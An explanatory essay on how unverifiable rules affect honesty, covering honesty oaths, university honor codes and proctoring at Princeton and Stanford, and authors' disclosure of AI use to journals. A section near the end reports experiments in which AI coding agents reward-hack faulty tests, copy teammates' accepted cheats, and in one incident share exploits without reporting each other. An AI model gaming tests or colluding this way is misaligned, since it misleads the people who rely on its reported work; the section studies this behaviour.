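Asking every time would solve that problem but might create another, because people learn to click through a box they see daily. On average, ticking a box worked about as well as retyping the oath, but with the most effective oath, people who retyped it reported 92.4% of their income and people who ticked a box reported 86.9%. More demanding pledges can also make people quit. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues at first asked some online workers to record themselves reading the honor code aloud, and 79% of them abandoned the survey, compared with 22% in the other groups.

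None of these experiments tested a promise not to use AI, and the largest one put an average of 17 pence of tax at stake. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioral economist who was not involved in that experiment, told Scientific American that researchers still need to test the successful oaths in the field and in other cultures. In the Kenyan coin-toss experiment, more people lied as the gain grew, so an oath's effect may shrink when a grade or a job depends on the answer.

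For a rule about AI, the evidence supports asking people to state with each submission that, for example, "No language model wrote or edited any part of this patch", rather than asking for a general commitment to integrity. If the most effective oath's effect carried over in full, about 13 of every 100 people would tell the truth when they would otherwise have lied, and about 18 would still lie.

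## How honor codes depend on what others do

An honor code is a community's system of pledges, shared duties and peer reporting that replaces some or all supervision. From 1893 until 2026, Princeton students wrote a pledge on every exam paper, had a duty to report classmates who cheated, and took their exams without a teacher watching. Each student could see or guess whether the others were cheating. This helped them stay honest in a way that a pledge signed alone at a computer does not, but it also gave them a reason to cheat if others did.

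In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they expect that enough others will follow it and that enough others think they should follow it too. A student may lose the first expectation but keep the second if he believes that half the class cheats even though almost everyone disapproves of cheating. Someone who would follow the rule regardless of what others did or thought, like some participants in the traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues, has a personal rule and doesn't need the norm.

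### What a rule reveals about other people

A rule that carries no penalty can still change behavior by informing people about what others do and approve of, if they care about those things. Legal scholars call this the expressive effect of law. Robert Cooter argued in *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998) that a community can settle into either of two stable patterns, one in which most people keep a rule because most others do, and one in which most people ignore it because most others do. A new law can move the community from ignoring the rule to keeping it if it leads everyone to expect that everyone else will comply. Richard McAdams stresses approval in *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). Lawmakers have reason to follow public opinion, so a new law is evidence of what the public disapproves of, and people who want to be well thought of adjust their behavior.

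Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested a weakly enforced rule in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006). Participants decided how much of their money to put into a common fund that benefited the group, although each of them earned more by keeping it. In some groups a rule required contributions, but the fine for breaking it was too small to make contributing profitable. The rule did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but people contributed much more when the group voted for it. They learned from the vote that the others meant to cooperate, and those who expected others to obey tended to obey.

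Groups that vote for a rule may simply contain more cooperative people. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) accounted for this by having a computer decide at random whether a group's vote counted, and comparing people who had voted the same way. A rule still increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it. Their rule changed the payoffs, though, so it had more force than Tyran and Feld's mild law.

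An obligation can also have some effect even if people don't vote on it. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2008) kept the financial incentives the same and varied only the required minimum contribution. People gave more when the minimum was higher, but the obligation did not sustain cooperation over repeated rounds.

A new rule can also increase breaches by suggesting that they are common. This may have happened in the German exam where signing a declaration doubled cheating.

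### How one cheat can spread

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences between people can decide whether a behavior spreads. Applied to cheating, a person's threshold is the number of others who must cheat before that person does. If ten students have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the student with threshold 0 cheats regardless of the others. That leads the student with threshold 1 to cheat, those two lead the student with threshold 2 to cheat, and so on until all ten are cheating.

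If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first student still cheats, but nobody else is willing to cheat after seeing only one person do it. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so researchers could hardly distinguish the two groups using a survey of attitudes, yet the number of students who cheat falls from ten to one.

The second group's honesty is fragile. Suppose a chatbot makes cheating so easy that one of the two students with threshold 2 now cheats whatever the others do. That makes two cheats, so the other student with threshold 2 joins in, then the one with threshold 3, and eventually everybody. A rumor can have the same effect. If the students wrongly believe that two people are cheating, both students with threshold 2 join in, which brings the actual number to three, and the rest follow. When a rule can't be verified, nobody can count the cheats, so people have to guess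 how many there are.

Real people seem to respond to one another less sharply than this. In the traffic-light experiments, a difference of about 80 percentage points in expectations went with a difference of 23 points in obedience. At that rate, each additional 10 people per hundred who broke the rule would lead about three others to break it. Those three would lead about one more, for a total of around 14. Imitation would make the problem about 40% larger, but it would not cause a cascade through the whole community, because that requires each breach to lead to at least one more.

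That estimate comes from strangers who had less than a dollar at stake and lost nothing when others jumped the light. Students compete for grades, so an honest student can fall behind when classmates cheat. *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* (Cipriano, 2025) reports that Princeton students felt they had to choose between using AI illicitly and falling behind. One student, Pranjal Modi, was shocked by the high average on a difficult take-home exam and suspected, without proof, that many classmates had used AI. Modi said that many friends now avoided courses with take-home exams.

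### Colleges with and without honor codes

The best-known evidence that honor codes work comes from surveys by Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño. For *Academic Dishonesty* (1993), they surveyed about 6,000 students at 31 American colleges, some with honor codes and some without. Students at colleges with codes admitted to less cheating. Students' beliefs about their classmates' behavior predicted their own cheating better than anything else the survey measured, including how severe they thought the penalties were. A code was neither necessary nor sufficient for low cheating, since one college without a code had little cheating and one with a code more than a century old had a good deal.

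None of this proves that the codes caused the honesty. Students who dislike cheating may be more likely to apply to colleges with honor codes and to get in. Those colleges also tend to be small, private and residential, which could keep students honest without any code. Students' own cheating may also explain part of the link with classmates' behavior, because people who cheat like to think that everybody does. A student who has signed many pledges may also be more embarrassed to admit cheating in a survey. Nobody has run a real test, which would mean assigning codes to colleges at random.

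Changes within a single college avoid the problem of students choosing which college to attend, at least over a year or two. But they usually affect how many cases come to light as well as how many people cheat. Williams College recorded 25 honor code violations in each of two academic years, then 55 in the fall of 2025 alone. The Williams Record, the student newspaper, attributes the rise mainly to AI, but the college had also just changed the committee that handles cases.

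### Why Princeton brought back proctors

Princeton always relied on classmates to report cheating, as well as on the pledge. Dozens of them could see what happened in an ordinary exam room, though teachers could not. Under the old rules, a student who took an exam away from classmates had to be supervised by a proctor, because nobody else would be there to report cheating. The code was designed to make honesty a habit as well as to catch cheats. According to Hot Air's *At Princeton, the Honor Code Didn't Survive ChatGPT* (2026), the editorial that proposed the system had called proctoring "a means of bad moral education", because people treated as dishonest might become dishonest.

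In April 2026 Michael Gordin, the dean of the college, proposed that teaching staff supervise all in-class exams. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) gives the reasons. Students and faculty had increasingly asked for the change because they thought cheating had become widespread. AI tools had made cheating easier, and classmates were less likely to notice a student using a small device than one copying from notes. Students were also afraid that if they reported cheating openly, others would shame them or publish their personal details on social media, so many reports were anonymous and hard to follow up.

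Princeton's faculty approved the proposal to proctor exams on May 11, 2026, with one opposing vote, according to Bonette (2026) in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*. It took effect on July 1. The Honor Code had never mentioned supervision, so the faculty only had to revise its own rule. Students still sign the pledge, and a student committee still judges the cases. A proctor watches, takes notes and may have to testify, but does not interrupt anyone.

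The proposal combines three explanations: cheating became easier, reporting declined, and students changed their minds about one another. The student newspaper's surveys provide some evidence on each. The 1996 poll asked about in-class exams, while the later surveys covered seniors' whole time at Princeton, including written assignments.

| Survey | Admitted cheating | Knew of cheating and did not report it | Reported someone |
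|---|---|---|---|
| 2,002 students, October 1996 | 2% | 7% | Not given |
| Class of 2022 | 36% | Not given | Not given |
| Class of 2025 | 30% | 45% | 0.4% |
| Class of 2026 | 25% | 47% | Less than 1% |

AI clearly made some kinds of cheating more common. In a 2025 survey of seniors, 28% of respondents said they had used ChatGPT on an assignment that prohibited it, more than double the share a year earlier, according to an Inside Higher Ed article republished by AACRAO, an association of university registrars. Only 501 of 1,308 seniors responded, and the other 62% may have behaved differently. There is less evidence about exams. Cipriano reports that the student committee found 14 students responsible for using unauthorized material in in-person exams between 2020 and 2025, compared with seven in the previous five years. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions about thousands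 of exams, and AI was only one kind of unauthorized material. AI also led teachers who no longer trusted take-home exams to move them into the classroom, which made the honor system more important there.

Only 0.4% of seniors, about two people, reported a breach, while 45% knew of one and kept quiet, so only about one in a hundred of those who knew said anything. Students were reluctant to report long before ChatGPT or social media. In the 1996 poll, 60% said they would not report a close friend, although about 62% would report someone they did not know well. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Commitment to Honor Code Tenets Shaky* (1996) describes a student who had reported a classmate the previous year. She faced such hostile questioning at the retrial that she felt she was the one on trial, and the classmate was acquitted. Between 2014 and 2019 the committee received 118 reports and found students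 responsible in 24 cases, or about five a year, according to the Princeton University Honor Committee's *Aggregate Statistics, 2015-2019* (2020). A high risk of punishment can hardly have been what kept most students honest in those years.

Peer reporting also complicates Becker's advice to raise the penalty when detection is unlikely, because students may keep quiet if reporting a friend would get them expelled. Expulsion was long the only penalty at the University of Virginia, until the university introduced milder ones in July 2023. Reports have risen in every committee term since, reaching 101 in the 2025–26 academic year, according to the student newspaper, The Cavalier Daily (2026). AI spread over the same years, so some of the rise probably reflects more cheating. Still, where detection depends on peers, a harsher penalty can make detection less likely, and the expected penalty may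 fall.

The third explanation, changed beliefs, unexpectedly fits the Princeton surveys. Students had come to see cheating as widespread, yet the share of seniors who admitted it fell from 36% to 25% in four years. The more likely explanation is that students stopped counting some of what they did as cheating, although they may instead have become more honest while trust collapsed. In The Daily Princetonian's survey of the class of 2026, 27% of arts and sciences students and 46% of engineering students said that they used AI when it was banned. Both figures are higher than the 25% of the whole class who admitted violating the Honor Code. Unless different people skipped the two questions, some students broke a ban on AI without considering it a violation. Remote classes during the pandemic may also have raised the 36% figure, which came from the class of 2022.

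These surveys cannot show how much each of the three changes contributed, since all three happened at about the same time at one university. Introducing proctors will not separate the causes either, because a proctor makes cheating harder, supplies a witness willing to give a name, and reassures honest students that others are not getting away with it. Any of these effects could explain an improvement. The number of cases is also a poor measure of cheating. *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (The Daily Princetonian, September 2026) described a rise in cases involving AI, and proctors may increase the number further even if they deter most cheats.

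### The slower change at Stanford

Students at Stanford wrote an honor code in 1921, and for about a century the university did not allow proctoring. The university already had doubts about the code before ChatGPT was released, and began reviewing it in 2019. In 2023 a committee of students, faculty and staff proposed a study of proctoring, but the undergraduate senate voted it down. The faculty then voted to allow proctoring from that fall unless the students changed their minds. A newly elected senate approved the study, which replaced the faculty's plan, according to Stanford University's *President approves C-12 recommendations updating 102-year-old Honor Code*.

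After a pilot that began in 2024, Stanford's faculty senate voted unanimously on April 23, 2026 to permit proctoring of in-person exams, though Stanford, unlike Princeton, does not require it. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who helped lead the study, said the old system put "an unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. According to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), instructors thought proctoring clarified the standards and reduced students' frustration. These impressions do not show how much cheating fell.

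In 2023, many Stanford students opposed proctoring because they expected it to make the campus more distrustful, and some feared that proctors would watch Black and brown students more closely. By 2026, more students favored it, and a physics professor said that students now arrived at exams expecting a proctor. Princeton students were more divided. In a survey of 806 students there, 50.1% favored proctoring and 44.9% opposed it, and a common objection was that students and teachers ought to trust each other.

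Princeton and Stanford both changed their rules after AI tools became common, but other colleges may not follow. The economics department at Middlebury College in Vermont began proctoring exams in 2014, but a proposal to extend proctoring to the whole college failed in December 2025.

### Changing the task instead of the rule

Proctoring helps only where someone can watch, and most university work happens elsewhere. Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu (2025) argue in *Talk Is Cheap* that rules about AI are not enough for that work. They distinguish discursive changes, which only tell students what they may do, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. Declarations of AI use and "traffic light" schemes that label each assignment red, amber or green are discursive. An oral exam, or a series of drafts that the student discusses with a teacher in class, is structural. Corbin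 and colleagues argue that discursive changes fail because nothing in the assignment makes students comply, so a university that relies on them may wrongly believe its grades are secure.

The Princeton survey suggests that instructions do have an effect. More than 80% of arts and sciences students in the class of 2026 used AI when their teachers allowed it, compared with 27% when they did not. Among engineering students, the share fell from more than 90% to 46%. Students may have understated their use of banned tools, teachers may ban AI mostly in courses where it is less useful, and teachers had some chance of noticing banned use. Even so, gaps of more than 40 points are hard to explain if rules that teachers can rarely check have no effect.

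Corbin and colleagues have a stronger argument about what grades are for. An employer reads a transcript to learn what a particular student can do. If 46% of a class used banned AI at some point, the employer can no longer learn that from the grades, even though the ban kept the other 54% from using it. The ban may even make the grades less informative by putting the students who obeyed it at a disadvantage. An unverifiable rule can therefore change many people's behavior and still fail at its purpose.

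Redesigning an assignment can also leave some skills untested. David Bell, a history professor at Princeton, replaced a take-home midterm paper because of concerns about cheating but kept the final research paper, which he considered too important to give up. A supervised exam can't test whether a student can spend weeks on a question in an archive. For work like that, a teacher must either rely on an unverifiable rule or not set the assignment.

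### When weak checks reduce goodwill

A middle course is to keep the old task and add a partial check, such as an AI detector or an occasional audit. Some experiments suggest that a weak check can be worse than none. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one participant received 120 points and could give some to a second participant, who received double the amount given. The second participant could first impose a minimum of 10 points. The first participants gave about 23 points on average when there was no minimum and about 17 when there was one. The minimum stopped the least generous from giving nothing, but many who would have given more gave only the minimum, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust.

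In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar result outside the laboratory. They studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. After six of the centers introduced a small fine, late pickups there roughly doubled, and they stayed at the higher level after the centers dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. They had also learned how little the center would do about lateness, and they still knew this after the fine was gone.

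Neither result holds in every case. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the Falk and Kosfeld experiment four times. People again resented the minimum, but usually not enough to cancel its benefit. Checks also did not discourage Bavaria's voluntary church-tax payers or make participants in the traffic-light experiment less obedient.

A check probably does the most damage when it makes people feel suspected but catches few violators. An example is a detector that misses most AI code and flags some honest volunteers. A proctor in a small exam room is different because the proctor can see a great deal and watches everyone equally. Some Stanford students came to expect proctors, which suggests that resentment also depends on what people are used to.

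### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, now do much of the work that these rules cover, often in teams whose members read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 of them. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

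The table shows results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheat | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

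Vaid interprets this as the effect of a social norm, since an agent that sees a cheat accepted learns both what others do and what the system approves. One sentence in the instructions had much the same effect on agents working alone. When told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although the same instructions forbade cheating.

A simpler explanation is that the agents copied a method that worked. Every honest program failed the test, and agents could see from a teammate's cheat how to pass. This probably explains some of the copying, because many agents cheated even after seeing the cheat rejected. It cannot explain all of it, because the audit note cut cheating from 96% to 68% in the same experiment while leaving the working code in view. Whatever the mechanism, the agents' response is far steeper than that of people at the traffic light, and steep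 enough for the kind of cascade Granovetter described.

Vaid also placed one agent that always cheated in each of several 256-agent networks, where every agent saw the work of six neighbors. Three rounds after the first cheat became visible, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem, compared with 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the cheating did not always persist. How well warnings worked also depended on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

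Models differed greatly in how they responded to accepted cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Agents have also misbehaved together outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, and finds no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. McCabe and Treviño faced the same difficulty because students choose their college.

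Peer reporting might work better among agents than among students, because agents don't risk losing friends by reporting. But in Vaid's experiments, catching and rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it while it stayed visible. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the shared record would help, and advises against marking any work as accepted until it has passed tests that the agents cannot see.

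## Rules that require people to disclose AI use

Most academic journals let authors use AI and ask them to disclose it. This requires much less of authors than a ban like Gentoo's would, because someone who used a chatbot to improve a paper's English keeps the benefit and only has to add a sentence.

Since the author keeps the benefit either way, it plays no part in the decision to disclose. Let c be the discomfort of hiding AI use, p the chance of getting caught, F the penalty for hiding it, and a the expected penalty for admitting it. A person who has used AI discloses it when

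c + pF > a.

If nobody can check, p is close to zero, and people disclose only if c, the discomfort of breaking the rule, is greater than a. This discomfort is probably small when the rule is on a web page and nobody asks about AI use, because authors can break the rule by saying nothing. A direct question raises c because hiding the AI use then requires a lie.

The penalty for admitting AI use depends on the people who judge the work. Avi Staiman writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that when he asks researchers at his training courses why they don't disclose, their main reason is fear that someone will hold it against them. A paper has to get past editors and several reviewers, and one person who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. If each of four readers had an independent 5% chance of blocking a paper because of the admission, the author's added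 risk would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

### How readers react to an admission

Experiments suggest that the fear of being penalized for disclosing AI use has some basis. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who use AI are seen as less competent. Readers mark down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and an "AI-generated" label lowers their opinion of the work mainly when they take it to mean that AI did everything.

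Experts may react differently to disclosure. Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning experts three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one written by a language model, and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes how a human reviewer rates a scientific paper. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested this on AI reviewers, which some conferences now use alongside people. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine learning conference, and replaced only the section on AI use. Six AI models rated the versions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each version changed the average rating, compared with a version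 stating that the authors had used no AI. Each range covers the results from different ways of asking the models for a rating. Only four of the six models rated the versions in the second and third rows.

| What the statement said AI did | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Wrote code and edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Helped with methods, analysis and interpretation | −0.05 to +0.05 |
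| Planned and ran the experiments and drafted the paper, with authors checking each step | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 |

None of the changes in the first three rows was statistically significant. Three of the six models significantly marked down papers whose authors said an AI agent had run the experiments, and all six significantly marked down papers that AI had supposedly produced alone. Even small deductions can matter at a competitive conference. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the best-rated 27.4% of papers. When one accepted paper switched to the statement that an agent had run the experiments, the significant effects raised its chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points more than a second review alone would.

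If human reviewers react the same way, authors who used AI to polish their English can say so with little risk, but those who let an agent run their experiments have a reason to understate its role. Under a disclosure rule, authors would then be least honest about the uses that readers most want to know about.

### Why silence is not read as guilt

In 1981, Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published a version of an economic argument predicting that people will disclose information even if no rule requires it. Suppose five people are selling used cars of quality 1 to 5, and each has a mechanic's certificate that shows the quality. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers assume a quality of 3, the average. The sellers of the two best cars gain by showing theirs. Buyers then assume that the remaining cars average 2, so the seller with a 3 shows a certificate too, followed by the seller with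 a 2. In the end only the worst car has no certificate on display, so buyers can infer that its quality is 1.

The argument would apply to AI use only if authors could not fake their disclosures. Authors who used no AI would then say so, those who used a little would say that, and readers would assume the worst about anyone who stayed silent. But an author who used AI can write "no AI was used" as easily as one who did not, and could use that sentence to avoid suspicion.

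*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes the same problem in peer review, where many journals forbid reviewers to use AI. Reviewers at these journals cannot disclose that they used AI without admitting they broke the rule, and they have no way to prove it if they did not. The paper argues that voluntary disclosure will not become a workable standard under these conditions.

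Suppose that 50 of 100 authors used AI and five of them admit it. Of the 95 who say nothing, 45 used AI, or 47%. A reader who knows these numbers should think a silent author slightly less likely to have used AI than the average author, for whom the probability is 50%. An author who admits using AI raises the reader's estimate from 47% to 100%.

Admitting AI use tells readers almost nothing new when nearly everyone uses it. If 98 of 100 authors used AI and five admitted it, 93 of the 95 silent authors, or 98%, would be users. Readers would also find a denial hard to believe. Disclosure may therefore become easier as AI use spreads, even if detection does not improve.

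### Five million papers

The largest study of journals' rules is *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, which Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They looked up the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that about 70% had one on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. One said it did not ask for disclosure because its staff could not consistently screen for AI use.

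He and Bu then estimated how much AI text the journals had published, using the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers from January 2021 to June 2025. They counted the adjectives in each group of abstracts and calculated the mixture of human and AI writing that would best explain the counts. The estimated share of AI text rose steeply and in parallel from 2023 onward in journals with and without policies. Its average monthly growth, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

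The similar growth of AI text in journals with and without AI policies is weak evidence against disclosure rules, because nearly all the policies allowed authors to use AI for writing, and authors who used more of it could comply by saying so. The comparison was also imprecise. In one subgroup, AI text grew by about 8% a month in journals with policies and shrank by about 2% a month in journals without them, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

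The dates of the policies are also missing. A journal that adopted its rule in December 2024 counts as having one for the whole period, including the years before the rule existed. Between January and October 2025, nearly 800 more journals began to require disclosure. Misclassifying journals this way makes the two groups look more alike than they were.

The share of papers that disclosed AI use is a better test. He and Bu obtained the full text of 164,579 papers. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI to help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the share of papers that disclosed it.

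The 40-to-1 ratio implies that about 17% of papers contained AI text, but it rests on very few disclosures. The sample included 4,513 papers from 2025, so a disclosure rate of 0.43% means at most about 19 papers. Six more disclosures would have lowered the ratio to about 30 to 1.

Some of the authors who didn't disclose AI use broke no rule. The method cannot distinguish a paper that a chatbot wrote from one whose grammar it corrected, and many journals don't require authors to disclose copyediting. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* calls this exemption the most widely accepted position. AI text also grew faster in papers from countries where English is not the main language, which suggests that much of the AI use was for help with English.

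The count covered only statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so it may have missed other authors who disclosed AI use elsewhere. Some journals ask for the statement just before the references, and a few ask for it in a cover letter or an online form that readers never see. Authors also do not always follow the instructions. An editor interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* could not recall seeing a statement in the methods section, where the journal's policy suggested putting it, and usually found it at the end of the paper.

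Even so, a smaller study with a different method found a similar gap. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in JAMA Network Open, a medical journal that requires disclosure. Of the 195 articles it flagged, six (about one in 32) disclosed AI help with the writing. Some of the 195 were probably false alarms, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of a month's articles before chatbots became popular. But it missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors said they had used AI, perhaps because they had used only a little.

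It seems safe to conclude that most published papers written with AI did not mention it. He and Bu suggest that authors may fear stigma, find the rules unclear, or not know about them, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasizes the first in its title. He and Bu describe authors as taking a "cautious approach", but Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, said, "I would describe it as a lie."

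Some evidence suggests that authors deliberately hide their use of AI. In the spring of 2024, studies and news reports publicized several words that chatbots overuse. Authors soon began to use those words less, while lesser-known chatbot words kept spreading. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* suggests that some authors may have learned that the words were bad style and that others may have been hiding their use of AI. Staiman, whose company edits research papers, reports a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

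### Did journals' policies increase disclosure?

Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with AI policies, but this does not show that the policies work, because about 70% of the journals had one. If policies made no difference and the sampled papers were spread evenly across journals, about 53 of the 76 disclosures would have come from journals with policies, and about 51 did.

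With only 76 disclosures, chance alone could move the two-thirds figure by about ten percentage points in either direction. If journals with policies published 70% of the sampled papers, the data would be consistent with policies raising the disclosure rate by half or nearly halving it.

The 70% is an uncertain baseline because it is a share of journals, and the comparison requires a share of papers. The sample also overrepresented journals that make more than three-quarters of their articles free to read. They supplied two-thirds of the full texts but about 27% of the papers in the original collection. If journals with policies published half of the sampled papers, their two-thirds share of the disclosures would mean their authors disclosed twice as often as authors in other journals. If they published 80%, it would mean their authors disclosed about half as often. So this finding does not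 show whether the policies worked.

*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found disclosures in 51 of 2,046 articles. Of the 13 journals that published these disclosures, 12 gave authors guidance on disclosing AI use. That would suggest that guidance increases disclosure only if guidance was less common among the nine journals with no disclosures.

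### Asking a direct question

Since April 2024, the BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, has required everyone who submits a paper to say whether they used AI and how. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 submissions to 49 of the group's journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 submissions, or 5.7%, and 87% of those authors said they had used it to improve their writing.

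In surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers say they use AI. An early version of *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions* therefore concludes that mandatory questions may have only limited value. But the surveys ask whether a researcher has used AI, whereas the BMJ asked about one paper. Such figures can be very different, as in the Prolific study, where most workers had used ChatGPT at least once but very few submissions involved it.

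A fairer comparison is with the share of papers that show signs of AI use. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* cites an analysis of word use in biomedical abstracts from 2024 that put this share at 13.5% or more. If the BMJ's submissions were similar, at most about two in five authors who used AI disclosed it. This is broadly consistent with a 2025 survey by the publisher Springer Nature, in which researchers reported that about half of their AI use went undisclosed. Among PhD students and early-career researchers, the figure was more than three-quarters.

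Two in five is still a minority, but it is far more than one in 40. Some of the difference comes from what each study counted. He and Bu looked for published statements about help with writing, while AlFayyad and colleagues counted authors' answers to editors about any use of AI. Authors may also be more willing to tell an editor than the public.

Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of the manuscripts they submitted to JAMA Network Open between September 2023 and May 2025, according to Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. Wolfrath and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the published articles they examined from the same journal disclosed AI help with the writing. Their count began in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and left out other uses such as data analysis, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Published statements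 therefore seem to understate how often authors are honest when a journal asks them. Perlis and colleagues also looked at peer reviewers, whose guidance forbade some uses of AI. No more than 0.9% of reviewers at any journal admitted using it.

Computer science conferences get far more disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined papers from two of them. EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, let authors disclose in the paper or in a checklist. ICLR 2026 encouraged a separate section on AI use, and ICLR 2027 made one mandatory. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of these mandatory sections while preparing their experiment, and none claimed that the authors had used no AI.

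| Where | How authors could disclose | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers since 2023, from He and Bu | Rules differed by journal | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network, 13 journals, 2023–2025 | Question at submission | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| BMJ Group, 49 journals, 2024 | Question at submission | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | In the paper or a checklist | 3,216 | 40% |
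| ICLR 2026, submissions | Separate section encouraged | 19,525 | 64% |
| ICLR 2027, sampled submissions | Mandatory section | 160 | 99% |

Disclosure rises down the table as the request becomes harder to overlook, but other things change too. Computer scientists took up AI earlier than doctors did, and the conference papers are more recent. By late 2026 almost every machine learning researcher probably used AI for something, so admitting it revealed little and denying it would have looked odd. The ICLR 2027 sample also contained only papers with a disclosure section, so its figure excludes authors who left the section out. The high rates show that many people will disclose AI use when a form asks and their colleagues do the same, but they do not show how much of this is due to the form.

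### What people admit to

An author can also comply with a disclosure rule by reporting a minor use of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary it was to disclose AI help with each of 21 tasks. Generating artificial data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability was among the lowest-scoring tasks. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR 2026 disclosures mentioned editing, and 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data. Researchers use AI more often for editing than for generating data, so the difference does not prove that anyone hid the more serious uses.

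Some disclosures appear to have been a formality. The same statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. According to the statement, a language model had only helped with the wording and had played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged the statement itself as AI-generated.

The ICLR 2027 statements were more varied. Of the 160 statements, 61 mentioned AI help only with writing and related tasks, while 98 reported help with code or research. In 24 of those 98, AI had done research work largely on its own. The new policy listed tasks such as implementing methods and interpreting results, which may have prompted fuller answers. AI had also become much better at research by then, so authors had more to report.

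Asking about specific tasks should help, because the most effective honesty oath was also the most specific. Staiman mentions a young researcher who does not report AI help with tasks he could have done himself. A question about specific tasks would remove that excuse, but not the fear of a penalty. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that journals rarely state how they will treat a disclosure. Authors may worry that polished English will count for less if AI helped with it, or that, if their English is poor, a journal will ask why they did not use AI.

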